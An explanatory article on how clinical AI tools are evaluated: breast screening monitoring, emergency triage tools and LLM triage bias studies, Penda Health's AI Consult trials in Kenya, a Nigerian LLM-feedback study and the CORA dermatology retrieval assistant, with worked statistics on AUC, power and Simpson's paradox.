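The alternative is to match interval cancers from the cancer registry to the score of each woman's last scan. This measures the most important outcome and requires no extra scan reading, but the cancers can take two years to appear, and a faulty threshold would stay in use in the meantime.

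Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, said in Lund University's announcement that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and that starting mostly requires connecting the software to existing IT systems. Her team also wrote in its first paper on the trial that hospitals would need a system to monitor the algorithm's performance. This is easier with the arrangement Sweden tested than it would be with the Spanish one, because one radiologist still reads every low-risk scan. A programme can count the cancers found in those scans as it goes along, and a rise would give warning long before the interval cancer figures were available.

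## Emergency departments: AI advice on who is seen first

In an emergency department, a nurse has minutes to judge how long each new patient can safely wait, usually before anyone has run a test. American hospitals most often use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from level 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to level 5, for problems that are not urgent.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment (level 1), and then whether waiting would be too risky (level 2). For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources the visit will take, such as blood tests or scans. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Very abnormal vital signs can move a patient to a more urgent level. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), the scale relies heavily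 on the nurse's intuition, and the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 takes little account of the risk that the patient will get worse. First impressions can also affect which level the nurse chooses. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* gives the example of a nurse who initially thinks a patient is stable and then chooses a level that isn't urgent enough.

Undertriage means ranking a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means ranking them as more urgent. Undertriage can leave someone who is having a heart attack sitting in the waiting room. INFORMS (2026) describes the harms as unequal, since underestimating a risk can be fatal while overestimating it may only lead to more tests. But an overtriaged patient also takes a bed and a doctor that a sicker patient may need. Overtriage can also delay the patient's own care, because many hospitals send levels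 4 and 5 to a fast track while level 3 waits for an ordinary bed.

### A second estimate for the nurse

TriageGO, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University, recommends an ESI level for each patient. It uses information the nurse already collects: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, uses this information to estimate three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted to hospital. If either of the first two risks crosses a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 using the risk of admission instead of the nurse's guess about resources.

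The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of what raised or lowered the risk. The nurse marks whether they agree and then assigns a level, which can differ from the recommended one. Because the nurse sees the recommendation first, the hospital has no record of what the nurse would have chosen alone.

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2025 as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. They compared the 180 days before and after three emergency departments in one Connecticut health system adopted the tool. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, give the counts from that study, from which the top row here follows by subtraction:

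| ESI level | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Total | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses moved a large share of patients out of the middle level and into the fast track. This would be dangerous if some of those patients were seriously ill, but *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), an article on the evaluation, reports that nurses also became better at identifying patients who went on to need critical care. The share of patients in levels 1 and 2 fell, so this improvement seems to come from better sorting rather than from calling more patients urgent. The researchers did not follow patients over the longer term, so they would probably not have counted it as an error if the fast track sent someone home who fell ill a week later.

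The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The article reports that the sickest patients' wait for transfer to critical care fell by more than two hours. Nurses had no fewer patients to assess. The time was saved later in the visit, because more patients took the faster route through the department.

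### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after study can show that something changed when the tool arrived, and it is most convincing when the change is large and directly related to what the tool does. The rise in levels 4 and 5 from 24% to 35% of visits meets both conditions. It's hard to think of a season or a new policy that would have had this effect at three hospitals with different start dates.

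The 5% reduction in length of stay is less certain because the 180 days before the tool was introduced and the 180 days after fall in different halves of the year. The rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023. If the first and last hospitals started in those months, the study compared a winter without the tool to a summer with it at both, and the first winter was during the pandemic. As in the German screening study, statistical adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers measured.

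Levin and colleagues also credit the tool with making room for 9.6% more visits (7,795) without extra staff or space. In their model, they assume that a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients. By that reasoning, roughly half of the growth had some other cause, perhaps patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. Their financial estimates are based on all of the growth. They estimate that revenue rose by $15.4 million, of which the hospitals kept $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if each extra patient costs as much as the average one. Levin and another of the researchers work for the company whose subsidiary sells TriageGO and stand to earn royalties from the tool.

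A stronger design would have hospitals start using the tool in random order, or would track similar hospitals without it over the same months. Randomising individual patients also removes the effect of the season, but it does not guarantee a believable result. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard scales. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester Triage System (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%). An estimate that precise would need about 370 deaths among the 6,000 patients in the Manchester group, or 6%. Deaths in emergency departments are normally well under 1% of visits. The study had one author at one hospital in Istanbul, and it would be unwise to rely on its figures until someone repeats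 it.

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the software. Nurses who usually agreed were generally more accurate than the software alone, so on balance their few overrides improved its recommendations, while nurses who often disagreed were less accurate than the software alone. The researchers point out that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when the software was wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that agreeing more often would make a nurse more accurate.

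Adding a nurse's judgement to a model's does not always improve accuracy. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, nurses predicted at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They were right 81.6% of the time, a machine learning model was right 85.4% of the time, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. But predicting admission is a narrower task than judging urgency, and a nurse's advantage may lie in noticing that someone looks ill.

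### AUC and the choice of threshold

Most studies of triage models report accuracy as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which patients count as urgent. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true cases but raises more false alarms. The curve plots sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen critically ill patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who isn't critically ill. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

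Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and got an AUC of 0.874, which means that, given a sicker and a less sick patient, the models would rank the sicker one higher about 87% of the time. The studies differed a great deal, and Ashour and El-Banna estimate that the AUC at a new hospital could be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

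A hospital does not use the whole curve, however. It uses the threshold it has chosen. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A model with an AUC of 0.874 could then give any of these results:

| Specificity at the threshold | Critical cases found | Critical cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98 | 102 | 490 |
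| 90% | 126 | 74 | 980 |
| 70% | 173 | 27 | 2,940 |

The first threshold misses half of the critical patients, while the last would produce more false alarms than the department could handle. A real model's scores may not follow bell curves, so two models with the same AUC can also perform differently at the same specificity. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a version of TriageGO that doubled every risk estimate would have the same AUC but would put many more patients over the thresholds for levels 1 and 2. For the same reason, a high AUC at one hospital does not mean that the thresholds used there will suit another.

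Ashour and El-Banna modelled AI-assisted triage at assumed thresholds and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. That is between about one and ten extra false escalations for each additional critical case caught, depending on where in each range the true figures fall. Most emergency doctors would probably accept this trade if there were beds for the extra patients. But no one has observed these numbers in a hospital, and Ashour and El-Banna say the evidence does not establish that AI is better at the thresholds that matter to clinicians.

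### Language models as triage advisers

An LLM can read a nurse's free-text notes, unlike a tool with a fixed list of inputs. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 picked the more urgent of two patients 88% of the time, compared with 86% for a physician.

Assigning a level is harder than comparing two patients. INFORMS reports a test in which an LLM gave the correct ESI level in 56% of cases, close to the 59% reported for people. It undertriaged only 2% of cases, so about 42% got a level that was too urgent. Erring in this direction is cautious, but a department that did so this often would lose much of the benefit of sorting patients.

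In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five LLMs with ten physicians. For each written case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit in person, or needed a test or referral. Similarly, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to use more colourful or more anxious language.

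On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's language was more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and that of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 16.

The rewriting might have changed something medically relevant, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across all the kinds of rewriting, and two other models lost 13 or more. Selecting cases this way almost guarantees that the physicians' scores stay steady, so the comparison favours them, but the models' losses are real. All five models are now old, and the cases came from online questions, exam material and artificial patient summaries rather than from real triage.

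### The same patient with one detail changed

Changing one detail and running the case again is also the standard way to test for bias. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The patients in each pair had the same symptoms and vital signs, and differed only in gender and first name. Five LLMs then assigned ESI levels.

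The urgency level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate but gave men the less urgent level slightly more often than women, so a high rate does not necessarily mean bias against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest imbalance, giving the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was 1.34. Asking the models to reason step by step, a common way to improve their answers, made all five agree less with the levels nurses had assigned and four of them more sensitive to gender.

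Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested more recent models on a single set of symptoms: a persistent headache, blurred vision, visual disturbances and morning nausea. Each model saw each version of the patient 30 times. These are the shares of young patients it sent to the emergency room:

| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
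| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

For the women, the models usually settled on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For the men, they kept a tumour on the list of possible diagnoses. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both, and the difference in diagnosis disappeared at age 65. The result shows that newer models can still make this kind of error, but not how common it is, because Wong tested only one set of symptoms and may have picked an unusually bad case.

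These two studies measure inconsistency, but when a model gives two identical patients different levels, it isn't always clear which level was wrong. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem by using what later happened to real patients. The center announced the study in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), and *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes its method. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked several LLMs which to see first. With neutral records, the models chose correctly well over half the time, picking the patient who later deteriorated.

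The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record. A note that the patient visited the emergency department often switched a model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results among the models, but the note about frequent visits made choices somewhat worse for every model and in both hospitals' records. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent effect.

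Frequent visits might reasonably count as weak evidence that a patient is less ill. The researchers therefore also tested neutral wording of the same idea, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", to separate the effect of the information from that of the stigma. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so at least part of the effect came from the wording, which a hospital could change.

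### Whether a nurse can notice the bias

A nurse can judge whether a recommendation of level 3 is right for a woman with chest pain, but cannot tell from it whether the model is biased by sex, because the nurse does not see what the model would have recommended for a man with the same symptoms.

The difference in how the model treats men and women would be hard to spot even with matched pairs to compare. In 1,000 of Young and Matthews's pairs, Gemini-3-Flash would give the man and the woman different levels in about 117, rating the woman less urgent in 67 and the man less urgent in 50. Chance alone quite often produces a gap of that size, and it would take around 1,600 pairs for the gap to stand out clearly. A nurse has no such pairs to compare, because the men and women who come in differ in age and complaint, and the nurse often never learns what happened to them.

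The model's explanation may not help either. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is more common in young women, so a nurse who reads that diagnosis has little reason to object. The mistake is to base the patient's urgency on the most likely diagnosis when a tumour is still possible.

A nurse can still correct a biased recommendation without knowing that it is biased, because someone who is grey and sweating looks ill whatever their record contains. This protects patients only if the nurse does not share the model's bias, and some nurses may share it. Young and Matthews cite a long line of research in which emergency staff undertriaged women with heart disease, and Alexander notes that staff often take patients labelled as frequent visitors less seriously. The nurse and the model may often make the same errors about these patients, so the nurse's check would be least effective for the people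 who most need it.

The hospital is in a much better position to find the problem. It can run thousands of old records through a model twice, with one detail changed, and count how often the level changes. But it needs to choose the right statistic. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most lopsided model in the study, yet its levels matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for women and men, so a hospital that checked only that match would have approved it.

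Hiding personal details from the model sometimes reduces the imbalance. When Young and Matthews hid the patient's name, age and gender from Gemini-3-Flash, the share of pairs with different levels fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the model answers the same question twice. Its agreement with the nurses' levels fell by only 2.3%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the imbalance disappeared when they hid age as well, but partly returned when the model could see the patient's age. Age matters a good deal in an emergency, so hiding it from a triage tool could cause other errors.

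### Advice that doctors stop opening

All of this assumes that someone reads the advice. SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors but does not set triage levels. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in August, tested it for four weeks in a large hospital. The study covered 1,138 patients in two units, only one of which had the system. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) reports that expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

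Doctors also used the system less as each shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of the patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about 12% six hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in the shift, or the doctors may have felt they no longer needed help with familiar problems. They were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing to use it where it was worth the time.

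Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, the developers had said that the system had already cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes.

TriageGO's recommendation appears on the nurse's screen automatically, so a hospital can't see nurses losing interest through falling use, as it can with a system that doctors have to open. A tired nurse who stopped checking the recommendations would probably accept more of them, and the hospital could easily mistake the rising agreement rate for growing trust in a good tool. Comparing agreement in the first and last hours of a shift, for patients with similar complaints, would help the hospital distinguish fatigue from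 trust.

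## Clinics in Kenya: AI checks the clinician's notes

The emergency doctors who tried SHAKED had to open it to get its advice, and fewer did so as the weeks passed. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had a similar problem with its first AI adviser and rebuilt it as AI Consult, which clinicians don't have to open. AI Consult reviews the clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The clinician makes each decision before the AI checks it, and then decides whether to change it.

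Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. A second opinion is hard to get because sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people.

### The version that clinicians had to ask

In the first version, from February 2024, the clinician pressed a button in the electronic medical record and chose what kind of feedback they wanted. The LLM GPT-4o then read the notes and wrote a reply of up to several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that uptake was limited because clinicians had to ask for help and because asking interrupted the visit. A clinician who does not suspect a mistake also has little reason to ask.

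Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024, and that use was rising at nearly every clinic. Physicians on their team reviewed 1,469 of these visits and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of the AI's replies (3.4%). In one, the model interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

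The reviewers considered some of the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and the clinician adopted all or part of that advice in 67 of them (58%). The reviewers also found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and judged that the tool had helped to reduce or remove the risk in 118 of those visits (22%). The model had usually addressed the problems in the notes, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

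### How the current version works

Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it runs during a visit:

1. The clinical officer types notes as usual. When they leave an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers.
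2. The model checks the notes against instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
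4. The clinician changes the decision or leaves it as it is. After a change, the system checks the notes again.

In one example from OpenAI, a clinician diagnosed a patient with bacterial tonsillitis but did not mention the anaemia shown by a blood test already in the record. After the alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. An alert like this is quick to verify, because the clinician only has to look at the test result again.

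Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised a red alert for every gap in the patient's history. These were more alerts than clinicians could act on, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

### Fewer errors in the notes

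Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool between January and April 2025. Penda had given it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study's stated total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

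The paper gives the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one error. Together these give the approximate error rates in each group:

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in errors is 7% to 24% for diagnosis and 7% to 18% for treatment, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear what the raters were measuring, since they found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests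 that the high starting error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

The raters saw only what the clinician had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and by the end of the study the median clinical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. The tool could therefore raise a clinician's score by getting them to record a symptom they had already asked about, even if they treated the patient no differently. History-taking, which depends most on what the clinician writes down, improved the most.

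The tool did little to reduce treatment errors until Penda worked on getting clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The final alert was red in 35–40% of visits in both groups. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with AI and stayed at about 40% without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this second period, so it reflects the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

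The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks.

Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also reviewed two deaths, one in each group, and judged both potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool and so could not see its red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. It produced several red alerts, but they were not displaying reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

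### The randomised trial

The physicians' ratings are a *process measure*, which records what clinicians do, such as the diagnoses they write down and the drugs they prescribe. An *outcome measure* records what happens to the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the tool improved outcomes. The trial ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients.

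The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

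The notes did improve. The panel also reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific actions. Among patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more, clinicians made the right choice about whether to give antibiotics for 42% with AI and 46% without. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI and 5.5% without. Chance could explain both differences.

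Spending on antibiotics, however, was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group after adjustment, while running the model cost $0.04. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool again saved no time.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

The raw percentages suggest slightly more failures with AI, and the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer. This can happen when the two groups see different proportions of their patients at clinics where failures are common. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two imaginary clinics:

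| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis shows the benefit because it compares patients within each clinic.

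The real trial was vulnerable to this problem because the researchers randomised clinicians, who work at particular clinics and see different numbers of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The same thing can happen with individual clinicians if a few who see many patients also have high failure rates. An uneven mix probably caused the reversal, but confirming this would require the failure rates for each clinic and clinician.

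The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since the mix of clinics had nothing to do with the software. But a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

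### What clinicians did with red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, the advice that clinicians have to acknowledge:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly 91.8%, neutral 4.0%, unsafe to some degree 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's choice justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

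The panel disagreed with 716 of the clinicians' choices. Only 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of those choices involved advice the panel considered safe. The clinicians ignored only 232 alerts altogether, so in many of the choices the panel disagreed with, they must have followed only part of the advice. In most of these cases the clinicians left good advice unused, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

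The clinicians may have had good reasons that the panel could not see. A patient may refuse a test or be unable to afford it, and safe advice may not be worth the time it takes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to NPR, found the AI's suggestions helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Once, a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect that she says she would have missed.

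Reviewing red alerts also cannot show what the AI overlooked. In the 2025 study, physician raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colour is informative, but by the raters' standard the AI still missed many errors when it showed green. A clinician who takes green as approval may be less likely to recheck the treatment.

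### Physicians who saw the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The physician therefore didn't have to rely on notes alone to rate the plans, and the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care.

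The health workers liked the feedback. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans reduced that by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Missing medications became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. (Because of an early software error, these ratings cover only about 450 of the patients.)

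Three academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. In their ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points in the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients. With so few patients, chance might explain the gap between the two sets of ratings. Abaluck and colleagues had picked these patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different.

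Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The reviewers, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term risk, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment.

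Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The LLM's feedback led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests. Only one (3.7%) was positive, compared with 11% in the broader screening, so the extra tests went to the wrong patients. When revising their plans, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, of which one was positive. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

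Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to sort the LLM's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. About 53% would, 35% would move it further away, and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. They rejected most of the advice but barely distinguished good from bad by this measure, so their review did little to filter it. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, however, and the health workers knew that their own plans would not affect the patient.

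Poor notes explain only part of this. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

### Whether better notes mean better care

Penda's clinicians order tests and medicines in the same system where they write their notes, so changing a prescription there can change what the patient takes home. A recorded diagnosis of anaemia also helps the next clinician, even if the patient feels no different within 14 days. However, the Nigerian study found that reviewers can prefer the AI-assisted notes even when physicians who know the patient see little improvement. Similarly, in the Kenyan trial, ratings of the notes improved but the counts of specific treatments did not.

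Patients' own reports have problems too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received medicines the raters judged inappropriate went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An unnecessary antibiotic may satisfy a patient more than correct advice to rest, so a tool that improved prescribing could look worse on this measure.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the effects easiest to attribute to an LLM tend to matter less clinically, while outcomes such as death have many other causes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better on their own. Clinicians' reasoning may therefore improve without changing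 many outcomes.

The trial's defenders also point out that it was too small to find a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that checks notes. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many patients. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a difference in hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, a senior member of the team, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

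Under the trial's planning assumptions, about 39,000 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction in treatment failure. Penda sees that many people in a few months, but finding enough clinicians would be harder. Patients of the same clinical officer tend to have similar results, so each additional patient per officer adds less information. At 90 patients per officer, as in the original plan, the trial would need about 430 officers, and Penda has just over 100. Under the same assumptions, no number of extra patients would make up for having so few officers. Having each officer alternate between working with and without the tool would help, but officers may carry what they learned from it into the months without it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed about the same among those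 without it.

The study had too little statistical power to rule out a benefit from AI Consult, but that does not show that the better notes led to better care. Penda could test whether they did with far fewer patients by using the Nigerian method and having a physician examine a random sample of patients after the clinical officer has seen them. The physician would check the diagnosis and treatment against their own examination, so a longer note would not by itself earn a better rating.

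## How well doctors judge AI answers: the CORA experiment and related trials

The Nigerian health workers followed the AI's good and bad advice about equally often. A tool that shows its sources might help, because a doctor can read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the answer. In August 2026, a team led from the German Cancer Research Center published a test of this idea with 46 physicians, using CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a dermatology tool the team had built.

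### How CORA answers a question

Ordinary RAG searches once and writes an answer from whatever it finds. CORA also checks whether it has found enough. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe the steps:

1. An LLM plans the search. It chooses which collections to look in and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
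2. The system fetches the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. The LLM decides whether these passages are enough to answer it. If not, it notes what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
4. Another model ranks everything found, and the ten best passages go to the LLM that gives the answer. That LLM has instructions to use only those passages and to list the ones it relied on.

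The library holds 72 European clinical guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 case reports. For the exam-style questions that the physicians answered, CORA searched only the guidelines and the textbook. The researchers used the case reports in a separate test, on questions drawn from patients described in journals since January 2025.

Searching helped weaker models more than stronger ones. On the exam questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 from 76.9% to 85.5% and that of GPT-5 only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On the recent patients, whose cases could not have been in any model's training data, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5 and from 51.3% to 62.2% for Llama 4. These figures exclude the questions for which CORA never rated its evidence sufficient, which made up more than half of each set, although a doctor in a clinic would ask such questions too.

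### What the physicians did with the answers

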